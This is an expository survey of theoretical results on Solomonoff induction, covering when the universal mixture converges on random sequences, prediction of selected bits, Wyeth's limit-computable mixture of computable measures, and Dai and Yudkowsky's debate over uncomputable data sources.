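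Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity presented the conjecture as a theorem, but the proof had a gap. In *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability* (2003), Hutter asked whether the "textbook result" was true. He later showed that no proof based only on M's dominance could settle the question.

By Solomonoff's theorem, the sum of M's squared errors along a sequence has a finite expected value under μ. This is not enough to prove that M's predictions converge on every μ-random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, proved that a quantity with a finite expected value is finite on every μ-random sequence if a program can produce lower bounds that converge to it. The sum of M's squared errors does not meet this condition because M's predictions are only limit-computable,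 so an error that looks large now may turn out to be small.

A halting oracle removes this obstacle, because it makes M's predictions computable. A sequence is *2-random* if it passes even the tests that use a halting oracle. *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) cites a theorem of Miyabe's that every version of M converges on every 2-random sequence. So if a version of M fails to converge on a sequence that passes all the ordinary tests, that sequence must fail a test that uses a halting oracle.

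### A random sequence on which M does not converge

Hutter and Muchnik constructed a sequence on which the predictions of some versions of M fail to converge. They start with any version and use it to choose the sequence, α, one bit at a time. If x is the string of the first n-1 bits, the n-th bit is 0 when M(x0) is at most 2^-n, and 1 otherwise.

M then gives the first n bits of α a probability of at most 2^-n, for every n. This is immediate when the n-th bit is 0. When it is 1, M(x0) is above 2^-n and M(x) is at most 2^-(n-1), so M(x1) is below 2^-n. By Levin's definition, α is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin.

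A program can guess α by using its current lower bounds on M in place of M. As the bounds rise, a 0 in the guess may change to a 1, and the bits after it may then change in any way. The guess therefore only moves later in dictionary order, like the running total for Ω, so α is limit-computable.

The second ingredient is a semimeasure ν, where ν(x) is the probability that an infinite sequence of fair coin flips starts with x and comes before α in dictionary order. This semimeasure is lower semicomputable because a sequence that comes before the current guess for α also comes before every later guess.

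Suppose that α continues with 01 after some beginning x. Every sequence that starts with x1 comes after α, so ν(x1) is zero and ν predicts the 0 with certainty. Every sequence that starts with x00 comes before α, so ν(x0) is at least 2^-(n+1), where n is the length of x0. Since M(x) is at most 2^-(n-1), it is at most four times ν(x0).

Hutter and Muchnik then mix the two:

M′(x) = (8/9)ν(x) + (1/9)M(x).

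M′ is lower semicomputable and dominates everything that M dominates, so it is an equally legitimate version of Solomonoff's semimeasure. Its probability for the 0 after x is at least

(8/9) / (8/9 + 4/9) = 2/3,

whereas the true probability is 1/2. In a random sequence, the pair 01 starts at a quarter of all positions. So at about a quarter of all steps, forever, the prediction of M′ is off by at least 1/6.

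At these steps the error in M′ favors the correct next bit, 0, but M′ loses this advantage at other steps. Because α is random, the total log loss of M′ on the first n bits of α stays within a constant of n, which is the loss of the fair-coin measure. The same holds for every version of M on every random sequence, so a failure to converge on such a sequence adds at most a constant number of bits to M's loss.

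M's probabilities approach 1/2 on the hostile sequence it defines in the guessing game, so that sequence is not an example of failed convergence for that M.

Hutter and Muchnik give a second proof, which is easiest to describe as betting at even odds. If M's predictions on α converge to 1/2, its capital eventually changes by less and less at each step. They construct another strategy whose capital on α jumps between 50 cents and a dollar infinitely often. An investor who puts 1% into this strategy and 99% into M's still sees jumps of about half a cent forever. So either M or the mixture fails to converge, though the proof does not determine which. The same argument works for an arbitrarily small share of the second strategy.

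### Two mixtures that do converge

Hutter and Muchnik also found two predictors that converge on every μ-random sequence, for every computable μ. The first, D, is a mixture of all computable measures. The second, W, adds enough other semimeasures to make the mixture lower semicomputable.

D includes only the measures from the list ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, … of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and gives the measure at position k in that full list the weight 2^-k/k⁶. The proof depends on how fast these weights shrink.

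D's predictions are not computable, but D has computable approximations. Let D_k be the mixture of the measures among the first k entries. A program for D_k needs k bits to record which of these entries are measures. We may not know the right bits, but some program contains them, so D_k is computable. We can therefore produce lower bounds on the total difference between the predictions of D_k and those of D_(k-1), which lets us extend results about expected values to individual random sequences.

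Even if the total difference has a small expected value, this step only guarantees that the total on a particular random sequence is at most about 2^K times that value, where K is the number of bits needed to describe the predictors involved. Here K is about k + 2 log₂ k, so the factor is about k² × 2^k.

The expected difference between D_(k-1) and D_k is proportional to the weight of the k-th entry, 2^-k/k⁶. Multiplying by k² × 2^k leaves 1/k⁴. Combining infinitely many such differences costs another factor of k², which leaves 1/k², and these terms have a finite sum. So the total difference between D's predictions and the true ones is finite on every random sequence, and D converges. (The proof measures differences by the squared Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities.)

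The proof works because the weights shrink exponentially, which cancels the factor of 2^k. M's weights shrink no faster than about 1/k², so the same calculation for M would give terms that grow almost as fast as 2^k.

Small weights make the regret bounds larger. If a computable measure is the 1,000th entry on the list, D's loss can exceed the measure's loss by up to 1,060 bits, compared with about 20 bits plus a constant for M.

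D also has the drawback that no program can enumerate the computable measures, and Hutter and Muchnik conjecture that D is not even limit-computable. W avoids this problem by including every entry on the list but cutting off those that lose too much probability. Hutter and Muchnik's *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* gives the simplest version of the rule, in which an entry keeps its values for strings of length n if their total probability is above 1 − 1/n. Otherwise, those values become zero.

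A measure always passes this test because its total is 1. A semimeasure that loses 1% of its probability on the first bit fails by length 100. A program can apply the test by waiting until its lower bounds on the probabilities add up to more than 1 − 1/n, so W is lower semicomputable. Every entry that is not a measure contributes nothing from some length onwards. On random sequences the ratio of W to D converges to 1, and W's predictions converge to the true ones.

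W dominates every computable measure, so it has the same kind of guarantee as M against computable predictors, with larger constants. M dominates W, because W is lower semicomputable, but W does not dominate M. Hutter and Muchnik proved that, for any number of bits, W's loss exceeds M's by more than that on some string. Even so, W converges on random sequences where M does not.

W's predictions are limit-computable, like M's. Normalising W gives a limit-computable measure that also converges on every random sequence. How quickly W converges on an individual random sequence is unknown.

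### Does any version of M avoid the problem?

Hutter and Muchnik's theorem did not rule out a universal machine whose M always converges, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still listed this as a possibility. Proof that such a machine exists would have given a reason to prefer some universal machines to others.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that for every mixture M of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, there is a sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin and on which M's probabilities for the true bits do not converge to 1/2. The theorem covers every semimeasure that comes from feeding coin flips to a universal machine, because Wood and colleagues showed that these are all such mixtures, apart from their value at the empty string. It does not cover universal semimeasures that cannot be written as mixtures of this kind.

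Lattimore and Hutter first proved an easier result, which concerns M's probabilities for both possible next bits. They again use the sequence α, but now test the M that defines it. They use a semimeasure q that equals M except on strings with an unjustified 1. A 1 at position n is justified if M assigns a probability above 2^-n to the string before it followed by a 0. A program can use lower bounds on M to confirm that a 1 is justified, so q is lower semicomputable and has some weight w in the mixture.

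All the ones in α are justified, so q equals M on every beginning of α, and Bayesian updating leaves q's weight at w forever. But wherever α has a 0, a 1 would be unjustified, so q gives it probability zero. At those positions, q's probabilities for the two bits fall short of 1 by at least M(1|x), the probability that M gives to a 1 after x. The sum of M's own two probabilities is therefore at most

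1 − w × M(1|x).

M(1|x) stays above some positive constant, because the fair-coin measure keeps a positive share of the mixture on any random sequence. So at every 0 in α, the sum of M's two probabilities falls short of 1 by at least a fixed positive amount, and they cannot both converge to 1/2. If w is 2^-10 and M(1|x) is 0.4, the shortfall is at least about 0.0004.

The harder theorem shows that the probability of the true bit also fails to converge, so the missing probability, which normalising would remove, cannot fully explain this failure. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that M converges on α. Subtracting half of ν's share from M then gives another universal mixture, whose probability for the last 1 in each run of ones is too high by a fixed amount. Lattimore and Hutter use this bias to work out where many of the runs end, which lets them compress some beginnings of α by a fixed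 percentage. Because α is random, it cannot be compressed in this way, so M does not converge on it.

The journal version, *On Martin-Löf (non-)convergence of Solomonoff's universal mixture* (2015), extends the result to normalised mixtures. It also shows that, for some positive ε and δ, there are infinitely many n for which at least a fraction δ of the first n predictions have errors larger than ε. The same paper gives a non-random sequence on which the predictions of every universal semimeasure converge to 1/2, so convergence does not imply randomness either.

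These theorems concern the fair coin. Saarinen's master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (University of Amsterdam, 2025), extends two of them to any computable measure whose next-bit probabilities always stay between ε and 1 − ε, for some ε > 0. One example is a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.9.

For each such measure, Saarinen constructs a version of M that fails to converge to it on some random sequence. The theorem is worded as if a single M fails for all these measures, but the proof builds M from the measure, so it shows only that each measure has such an M. Saarinen also proves that, for every universal mixture and every such measure, there is a random sequence on which the mixture's probabilities for the two bits do not both converge to the true ones. It remains open whether the probability of the bit that actually occurs must also fail to converge, as it does for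 the fair coin.

Some restriction on the measure is necessary. If a computable measure predicts every bit with certainty, its only random sequence is the computable one it predicts, and M converges on that sequence.

### Patterns that cover only some of the bits

So far, a computable measure has described the whole sequence, but often only part of the data follows a rule. Suppose every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and perhaps not even limit-computable. Solomonoff's theorem does not apply, because there may be no computable measure for which the sequence is typical. We would still like a predictor to learn to predict the copied bits.

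Let f be a computable rule that, after any string, either predicts the next bit or abstains. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that if f makes infinitely many predictions along a sequence and all of them are correct, then normalised M's probabilities for the predicted bits converge to 1, whatever the other bits are.

We can prove this using the fact that a sequence can break a rule for the first time only once, so M's probabilities for all the strings that end in a first violation add up to at most 1. We can use this probability to build a new semimeasure q.

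For each string x that has obeyed the rule so far and after which f predicts a bit, let v be M's probability for x followed by the wrong bit. We add to q a copy of M restricted to the strings that continue x with the right bit. We scale this copy down to a tenth and stop increasing it before its total exceeds v. The copies' probabilities sum to at most 1, and we can compute lower bounds on q from lower bounds on M.

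Suppose a sequence obeys the rule, and at j positions M gives the wrong bit more than a tenth of the right bit's probability. At each of these positions the copy reaches its full size, so it adds M/10 to q from then on. After all j positions, q is at least j/10 times M. But M is at least w times q, where w is q's weight, so j is at most 10/w. The same argument works with any positive fraction in place of a tenth, so the wrong bit's share goes to zero and normalised M's probability for the right bit goes to 1.

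The rule must halt on every string, including those after which it abstains. Otherwise, a program might be unable to tell whether a string has already broken the rule. Learning can also be slow. The argument allows up to 1,000/w positions where the wrong bit has more than a thousandth of the right bit's probability, and this limit keeps growing as the fraction shrinks. This is consistent with Bauwens and Kuznetsov's result that normalised M's errors on the copies can have an infinite sum.

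### Why unnormalised M can fail to learn the copies

The argument above compares the right bit with the wrong one, so it also shows that the probability unnormalised M gives the wrong bit tends to 0. But Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that M's probability for the right bit can fail to converge to 1. The rest of the probability belongs to programs that print nothing more.

A variant of Hutter and Muchnik's construction shows how such programs can keep a fixed share of M. The sequence β follows the same rule as α, except that each bit appears twice in the strings given to M. The data are β with every bit doubled, and M gives the first n pairs a probability of at most 2^-n. As before, a program can guess β, and each revised guess comes later in dictionary order.

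One semimeasure handles the bits of β in blocks of two. Suppose it has one unit of probability at the start of a block. The guess for the block can take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 in that order, possibly skipping some. The semimeasure reserves a quarter of a unit for each value and releases that quarter only if the guess reaches the value.

Suppose that the block is 00. In the data, this appears as 0000.

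1. The semimeasure gives the first 0 half a unit, which covers the values 00 and 01.
2. It gives the copy of that 0 only a quarter of a unit. The other quarter is waiting for the guess to reach 01, which never happens.
3. It gives the remaining two zeros the same quarter of a unit, so it predicts both with certainty.

Half of the programs that printed the first 0 wait forever for the guess to change and never print the copy, so the semimeasure loses half its probability at the copy. It makes up for this loss by predicting the second bit of the block with certainty. Over the whole block, its probability falls by a factor of four, the same as for a predictor that treats the bits of β as fair coin flips and predicts every copy with certainty. The semimeasure therefore keeps a fixed share of M's probability.

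The same thing happens when the block is 10. So whenever a block ends in 0, as about half of all blocks do, M's probability for the first copy in the block is at most 1 − w/4, where w is the semimeasure's weight. For a weight of 2^-10, this bound is about 0.9998. Because the probability falls short of 1 by at least w/4 in infinitely many blocks, M's total log loss on the copies is infinite.

Normalising helps here because it removes exactly this shortfall. It does not help with convergence on random sequences, where the relative probabilities of the two bits also fail to converge. M's failure on the copies does not affect the guessing game, since M eventually assigns the right bit a far higher probability than the wrong one and guesses every copy correctly.

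### Incomplete models

The theorem about selected bits requires a rule that is always right, but many partial regularities involve chance. For example, each even-numbered bit might copy the previous bit with probability 0.9, while the odd-numbered bits follow no known law. An ordinary hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture has to assign probabilities to the odd bits as well, so it may lose weight for predicting them badly even if its probabilities for the even bits are correct.

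Vanessa Kosoy (2017) addresses this problem in *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*. An *incomplete model* is a convex set of probability measures, which means it contains every mixture of its members. In the example, the set consists of all measures that give each copy a probability of 0.9, whatever they predict for the odd bits. Kosoy proves that for any countable collection of such sets, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability 1 to any set in the collection that contains the true measure. The true measure need not be computable.

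The forecaster works like the market in a logical inductor. It chooses forecasts that no gambler who bets on the incomplete models can exploit. If the forecasts kept straying from a set that contains the true measure, some gambler could profit from the difference.

Unlike the theorem about normalised M, Kosoy's theorem covers regularities that involve chance. But its notion of convergence is weaker than what a Bayesian mixture achieves when the mixture contains the true measure, because it gives less weight to events further in the future. Like Solomonoff's theorem, it holds with probability 1, whereas the theorem about selected bits holds on every sequence that obeys the rule.

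## Is a mixture of only the computable measures a better ideal predictor?

M mixes all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, including many that lose probability because their programs stop. A simpler ideal would mix only the computable measures. This mixture is a true probability measure and rests only on the assumption that the data come from some computable source. In 2026, Cole Wyeth showed that some choice of weights makes this mixture limit-computable. Like M, it has bounded regret against every computable predictor, but neither dominates the other.

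Sterkenburg notes that one of the four models in Solomonoff's original 1964 paper was a mixture of only the computable measures, and that Solomonoff already knew no program could compute it. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, calls the computable measures a seemingly reasonable class to mix, but explains that a larger class is usually chosen because no program can list them.

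### Why it seemed out of reach

A program can list all monotone machines, but it can't filter out the ones that sometimes stop. Wyeth and Hutter explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the theory must therefore include all the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

Identifying which machines give measures is harder than the halting problem. For any program p, we can build a machine that copies coin flips to its output but prints the n-th bit only after p has halted on input n. The machine gives the uniform measure if p halts on every input. Otherwise, it stops printing at the first input on which p runs forever and gives only a semimeasure. A method that could identify the machines that give measures could therefore identify the programs that halt on every input, and no limit-computable method can do that.

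Hutter and Muchnik's mixture D, which converges on every random sequence, has this difficulty. It includes only the measures from a list of semimeasures. They conjectured that D is not limit-computable, but added that the question seemed "not too interesting" because they needed D only as a step towards W.

### Repairing programs instead of removing them

Wyeth's construction keeps every program on the list and repairs the ones that fail. The same method is easier to see with functions on the whole numbers. Given a program p and an input m, we use a halting oracle to check whether p halts on every input from 0 to m. If it does, we return p's output on m, and otherwise we return 0.

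If p halts on every input, the new function is the one p computes. If p first fails to halt on input 7, the new function agrees with p on 0 to 6 and is 0 from then on, so an ordinary program can compute it from a table of seven values. The resulting list therefore contains all the computable functions and no others. The oracle never has to determine whether p halts on all inputs. *Covering the recursive sets* (2017) cites a theorem of Carl Jockusch that characterises the oracles that can produce such a list, and the halting oracle is one of them.

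Wyeth, Aram Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter worked out the version for measures. Wyeth believes Sterkenburg had told him it was possible, but he could not find it written down.

A measure is harder to repair than a function because its values must be consistent with one another. The construction therefore treats a program's outputs as constraints. If a program gives the probability of x as 0.25, to within 0.01, then that probability must lie between 0.24 and 0.26.

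1. Go through all strings in a fixed order, in stages. Each stage adds a string and asks the program for more precise probabilities for all the strings so far.
2. After each answer, check that the new interval lies inside the previous one for that string, and that some measure satisfies all the constraints together. These are finitely many linear inequalities, so a program can check them.
3. If an answer fails the check, reject it and stop for good. If the program never answers, the procedure never gets past that question.
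4. At any time, output the *leftmost* measure that satisfies the constraints accepted so far. This is the one that puts as much probability as possible on the earliest strings in dictionary order. Without any constraints, it gives the sequence 000… probability 1.

The intervals include their endpoints, since otherwise there might be no largest probability to assign.

Suppose a program correctly describes a coin with a 0.75 chance of landing on 1. When its answers are accurate to within 0.1, the probability that the first bit is 0 must lie between 0.15 and 0.35, so the leftmost measure sets it to 0.35. At a precision of 0.01 it becomes 0.26, and at 0.001 it becomes 0.251. These values converge to the true probability of 0.25, and the probabilities of all other strings also converge to their true values.

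Suppose a faulty program gives the string 0 probability 0.6 and the string 1 probability 0.5. To within 0.1, these could be 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.6, so they could still add up to 1. To within 0.01, they must be at least 0.59 and 0.49, which add up to 1.08, so the procedure rejects the answer that causes the conflict and stops. If we ignore longer strings, the leftmost measure gives 0 probability 0.6 and 1 probability 0.4, and every later bit is 0.

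### Why the mixture is limit-computable

The procedure turns every program into a computable measure. If the program computes a measure, the procedure runs forever and converges to that measure. If not, the procedure accepts only finitely many constraints, and a program that contains a list of them can compute the leftmost measure that satisfies them.

So for each program on the list, some other program computes the resulting measure, but no single program can do this for the whole list. While the procedure is waiting for an answer, no program can determine in every case whether the answer will ever come, and therefore whether the current constraints are final. If one program could compute all the measures, it could also compute their mixture, which Putnam's argument rules out.

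Wyeth believes the procedure would not work if it asked about all the strings in parallel, rather than in a fixed order, and accepted answers as they arrived. A faulty program might answer questions about the n-th string only if the n-th program halts. The procedure could then accept infinitely many constraints whose pattern encodes the halting problem, and the leftmost measure might not be computable. With a fixed order, the first missing answer blocks all the later ones.

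Let μᵢ be the measure that comes from the i-th program. The mixture is

C(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …,

where the weights are positive and sum to 1. C is a measure because it is a weighted average of measures. To approximate C(x), a program runs the procedure on the first k programs for k steps each, adds up the weighted results, and repeats this with larger and larger k. If wᵢ is 2^-i, all the programs after the tenth contribute at most 1/1024 in total. The estimates for the first ten converge, so the sum eventually stays within about 1/1024 of C(x). The same argument works for any other precision, so C is limit-computable, and so are its predictions.

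C differs from Leike and Hutter's measure mixture, which is not limit-computable for some universal machines. Their mixture keeps the infinite outputs of every machine, including machines that sometimes stop, and the resulting probabilities need not be computable.

### What this means for the conjecture

Wyeth's construction shows that at least one mixture of all the computable measures is limit-computable. This doesn't refute the conjecture about D, because D has different weights. D gives no weight to the entries that aren't measures, whereas C gives each failed program's weight to its repaired measure. Many programs lead to the same measure, so its weight in C is the sum of their weights.

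D itself is not limit-computable if it uses the standard list of all monotone machines. Its value at the empty string is the sum of the weights of the entries that are measures. The weights, 2^-k/k⁶, shrink so fast that each is larger than the sum of all later ones. The first entry is therefore a measure exactly when D's value at the empty string is at least the first weight. We subtract that weight if the entry is a measure, then test the second entry the same way, and so on. So a limit-computable D would give a limit-computable way to recognise measures, which is impossible. This argument does not show whether D divided by its value at the empty string is limit-computable. Hutter and Muchnik also conjectured that it is not.

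### Regret and normalisation

C can match M's regret bounds against computable measures. Wyeth's proof works for any positive, limit-computable weights that sum to 1, so we can give the i-th program the weight 2^-K(i), normalized to sum to 1. C's regret against a computable measure μ is then at most K(μ) bits plus a constant, the same bound as for M.

C has an advantage over M because its predictions always sum to 1. M's missing probability can prevent it from learning a rule that fixes only some of the bits, although Bauwens and Kuznetsov think this happens only for some universal semimeasures. But normalised M is also a limit-computable measure, and *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* points out that predicting with it is no harder than predicting with M. C's remaining advantage over normalised M is its simple interpretation. It is a weighted collection of computable laws, and its predictions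 come from ordinary Bayesian updating of those weights.

### Sequences on which M does better

Unlike C, M dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Wyeth notes that a negative result about selected bits implies that M has lower log loss than C on some infinite sequences.

Hutter and Muchnik constructed such a sequence for D. It consists of blocks, and block k has 2k + 1 bits. Let D_k again be the mixture of the measures among the first k entries. Each bit in block k is the one to which D_k assigns the lower probability, up to a small error, so D_k loses about 2k bits on the block.

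M loses less because one of its components copies D_k until the block starts and then predicts the whole block with certainty. Describing this component takes about k + 2 log₂ k bits, mostly to record which of the first k entries are measures. By the end of the block, M's total loss is therefore about k − 2 log₂ k bits lower than D_k's. The later entries don't help D much, because their weights are so small that together they add at most 2^-k × M(x) to D(x), up to a constant factor.

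After n bits, M leads D by at least √n − log₂ n bits, minus a constant. After a million bits, the lead is at least about 980 bits, minus the same constant. The sequence is not Martin-Löf random for any computable measure, so it looks atypical of every measure in D's mixture.

### Sequences on which C does better

M dominates D, because D is formed only by removing terms from a lower semicomputable mixture. But M does not dominate C, because some of the repaired measures have a short description as "the repair of program p" but no short description that an ordinary program could use.

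For example, suppose a program predicts that the data are all ones. Before giving the probability of a string of length n, it searches for a description shorter than a million bits for each number up to n. Only finitely many numbers have such a description, so there is a first length s at which the search never ends. The repaired measure then gives almost all its probability to the sequence of s − 1 ones followed by endless zeros.

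Suppose the program is 1,000 bits long. Ignoring constants, C's total loss on this sequence is at most about 1,000 bits with weights based on Kolmogorov complexity, while M's is about a million bits. M's loss is this large because its probability for s − 1 ones followed by a 0 is 2^-K(s), up to a constant factor. Replacing a million with larger numbers barely lengthens the program, so C's lead over M can be as large as we like. Each number gives a different sequence, though, and C's lead on each one is finite.

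### Does the new mixture converge on random sequences?

Every mixture M of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures fails to converge on some random sequence, while D converges on every random sequence. Wyeth has proved that C exists and is limit-computable. He expects that his algorithm also works with D's weights, which would give a limit-computable mixture that converges on every random sequence, but he leaves this for someone else to check.

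The check may be difficult, because Hutter and Muchnik's proof doesn't apply to C as it stands. The proof relies on k bits being enough to record which of the first k entries are measures, and so to compute D_k. Computing the first k terms of C also requires knowing where each failed program got stuck. In the example above, recording that takes about a million bits for a 1,000-bit program.

If C used D's weights, it would also have D's larger regret bounds. Normalised W is limit-computable and already converges on random sequences, so it is enough if only that convergence matters. However, it is not a mixture of only computable measures.

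### Which mixture is the more natural ideal?

Since M's predictions are not even lower semicomputable, Sterkenburg considers a forecaster who drops the computability requirement and asks only that the predictor converge to the truth for every computable source. He sees no reason for such a forecaster to prefer M to the mixture of computable measures. The mixture's predicted probabilities sum to one, and it seems more natural to assume that the data come from a computable measure than from a lower semicomputable semimeasure.

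M's assumption, unlike C's, needs an interpretation. Perhaps the most natural is that a monotone machine with random input generates the data. But such a machine may stop, whereas the original problem was to predict an endless sequence. Sterkenburg adds that if the data really could end, we could encode the end in the bits themselves. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* offers other interpretations. One treats the missing probability as a defect of the individual predictors and the mixture as a practical way to combine them. Another replaces a semimeasure with the set of all measures that give every string at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

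Wyeth's result strengthens Sterkenburg's argument, which assumed a forecaster who no longer cared about computability. A forecaster who uses C can make the simpler assumption and still meet Leike and Hutter's requirement that an ideal predictor be limit-computable.

The assumption that the source is computable is open to doubt. The statistician Mark Schervish, whom Sterkenburg quotes, joked that the limits on what statisticians can compute need not apply to nature. One answer is that the regret bound assumes nothing about the source and compares the mixture only with predictors that people could build, although the mixture is not one of those predictors because it is not computable.

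M has a better claim than C to being the ideal predictor, since it belongs to the class of semimeasures it dominates. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* mentions a related argument that M gives the best prediction bound of any lower semicomputable prior. C is not the best of any comparable class and, like every limit-computable predictor, is strictly dominated by others.

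M's other advantage is that a program can verify upper bounds on M's past loss, but C shares much of this advantage. Once the procedure accepts an interval, the final measure's value must lie within it. If the weights are computable, the lower ends of the accepted intervals give permanent lower bounds on C(x), and so upper bounds on C's loss. Unlike the bounds for M, these need not converge to the true value.

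Kusum describes a class of true measures that does contain its own universal predictor. The construction uses a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can consult the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, which avoids the contradictions behind Putnam's argument. It also redistributes the probability that a program loses by not halting, so every program gives a measure. One of these measures dominates all the others, and some reflective oracles are limit-computable.

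A forecaster who can't decide between C and normalised M can mix the two equally, and the mixture's total log loss will exceed that of the better one by at most 1 bit. But this gives up the assumption that made C attractive, because normalised M is not a computable law.

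## Could anyone meet data on which the difference shows?

A limit-computable predictor can gain an unlimited lead over M only on data from a source that is not computable. Such sources are easy to define, but it is less clear whether nature contains one, or whether a person who found one could predict it better than M does.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about this in a mailing-list thread, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009). Dai thought Solomonoff's method assumes that the universe is computable, and he saw no reason to assume that. Yudkowsky replied that the method is only meant to do as well as any computable probability distribution that someone could put over the universe. A person may believe in uncomputable physics, but if a program could reproduce their predictions, those predictions are already a component of M.

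The regret bound supports this reply, because it holds on every sequence and assumes nothing about the source. But it can be very loose. If the shortest program that reproduces someone's predictions is a trillion bits long, the bound allows that person a lead over M of about a trillion bits, which may be more data than they ever see. Abram Demski added that the argument doesn't single out M, since some uncomputable distributions dominate it.

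The bound also covers only log loss. Yudkowsky accepted that an environment could make all of M's decisions wrong, as in the guessing game, but he thought such environments were exceptional. He asked Dai for a more natural example.

### A sequence of Busy Beaver numbers

Dai's example uses the Busy Beaver numbers. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a fixed number of internal states and an endless tape. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before halting if it starts with a blank tape. No program can compute BB(n) for every n. Such a program would let us solve the halting problem by running each machine for BB(n) steps, since a machine that is still running after that will never halt. For the same reason, BB(n) eventually outgrows every computable function.

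The sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a 0, then BB(2) ones and a 0, then BB(4) ones and a 0, with the argument of BB doubling each time. A halting oracle is enough to compute these numbers, so the sequence is limit-computable. A mixture of M and a predictor that is certain of the sequence therefore beats M. Dai wanted to show that a person without an oracle could beat M too.

In a version from 2008, the players state the probability that another 0 will ever appear. Late in a long run of ones, M's probability gets very close to zero, because "ones forever" has a short program and few short programs print that many ones and then a 0. A mathematician who recognises the sequence remains sure that another 0 is coming.

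The mathematician's belief is correct, but it doesn't help predict the next bit. Suppose a program can compute the mathematician's next-bit probabilities, and that together they make another 0 certain. The program can then find a number N such that the mathematician gives a probability of at least 1/2 to seeing a 0 within the next N bits. If that window contains only ones, the mathematician loses at least one bit. The program can then find another such window, and so on. The Busy Beaver numbers grow so fast that the number of windows in each run eventually exceeds any computable function of n, and so does the mathematician's loss.

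M's loss grows far more slowly than the mathematician's. A program can contain a description of the n-state machine that runs longest before halting, which takes on the order of n log n bits. It can run this machine to find BB(n), then run all the smaller machines for that many steps to find the earlier numbers. M's total loss through BB(n) is at most on the order of n log n bits, so M eventually beats the mathematician by an ever larger margin.

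The mathematician can avoid these losses by always giving a tiny probability to the next symbol being 0. But the probability that a 0 ever appears is the sum of the probabilities that the first one appears at each later position. If that sum is close to zero, being sure that a 0 will come contradicts the mathematician's own probabilities.

Dai also proposed a betting game on the same sequence. In each round, choosing 0 pays $1 if the next bit is 0, and choosing 1 always pays 2^-100 dollars. A person who always chooses 1 does well. A player who relies on M chooses 0 whenever M gives 0 a probability above 2^-100, which it does at positions that are easy to describe, such as twice the previous Busy Beaver number. These choices are wrong because the end of a run eventually takes more than 100 bits to describe, even given the earlier runs. The player makes such choices in every run and so falls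 behind without limit.

Decisions based on M have this weakness even without an opponent who simulates M, but it is small. The player gives up 2^-100 dollars only in rounds where M's probability for a 0 is higher than 2^-100, so the amount given up in each such round is less than M's log loss in that round. The total shortfall in dollars is therefore less than M's total log loss in bits, even though the game has by then lasted more than BB(n) rounds.

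No observer would live to see any of this. The first three numbers are 1, 6 and 107, so the sequence has three zeros in its first 117 bits. The next number is BB(8), and even the record running time for six-state machines is too long to write out in ordinary notation. The observer would then see only ones for the rest of the universe's history, just as in a computable sequence that continues with ones forever.

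Dai's last argument was that a computable reasoner can use probabilities without being able to compute them. Suppose someone believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101) dollars. They can prove that the bet is worth more than a dollar without knowing either number.

M can handle a single probability like this, because some program contains the number BB(100), but it can't always handle an infinite list of them. If the log-loss game accepted definitions instead of numbers, a person could write "probability 1 for the next bit of the Busy Beaver sequence" in every round and lose nothing, while M's loss would grow without limit. But no computer could score this game reliably, because it would have to compute the sequence.

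### A box that solves the halting problem

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens who sell sealed boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one question per hour. Scientists test a box in every way they can and find no errors. An artificial intelligence that protects Earth from fraud uses a prior like Solomonoff's, so it gives such boxes zero probability and attributes the correct answers to chance. Dai thought most people would rightly come to believe the aliens.

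M's predictions depend on which questions we ask. Suppose we ask whether each program halts, in order, so the answers form the halting sequence. M gives the whole infinite sequence zero probability, but it loses only about 40 bits, plus a constant, on the first million answers, which would take 114 years to collect. Pure chance would give those answers a probability of 2^-1,000,000, so M predicts them far better than chance.

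We could instead use the box to find the digits of Ω. For any fraction, we can write a program that halts if the running total for Ω ever exceeds it, and ask the box whether that program halts. Each answer can halve the range in which Ω might lie. M predicts these digits no better than chance, so Dai's description is accurate in this case.

M can still learn to use the digits if they are part of its data, because every computable way of using them to predict later bits is a component of M. For example, if a second box prints the same digits after the first, M learns that the second is a copy. If people use the digits to work out which programs will halt, and the data later include which ones did, M's total loss exceeds theirs by at most a constant.

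A person with a box can therefore gain an unlimited lead by this method only if M isn't given all the box's answers. Dai suggested treating the person and the box as a single agent with an uncomputable prior. That agent can beat M, but the comparison is then partly between predictors with different information.

Yudkowsky discussed a similar case in his 2008 post *Complexity and Intelligence*, in which a light in the sky flashes solutions to the halting problem. He argued that observers could not tell from the light alone that its solutions were true, and would have to be built to trust it. Prediction needs only a small initial weight on programs that rely on the light. M contains such programs, and their weight grows whenever relying on the light improves their predictions of other data.

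### Berry's paradox

Dai used a variant of Berry's paradox to argue that no prior could allow for every kind of uncomputable source. The original paradox concerns "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters", a phrase that itself defines the integer in under sixty letters.

For any probability distribution P, let x be the first string to which P assigns a probability below 1/3^^^3 (3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high). The string x has a short description, so Dai thinks a universal distribution should not assign it such a low probability. P does, so P isn't universal.

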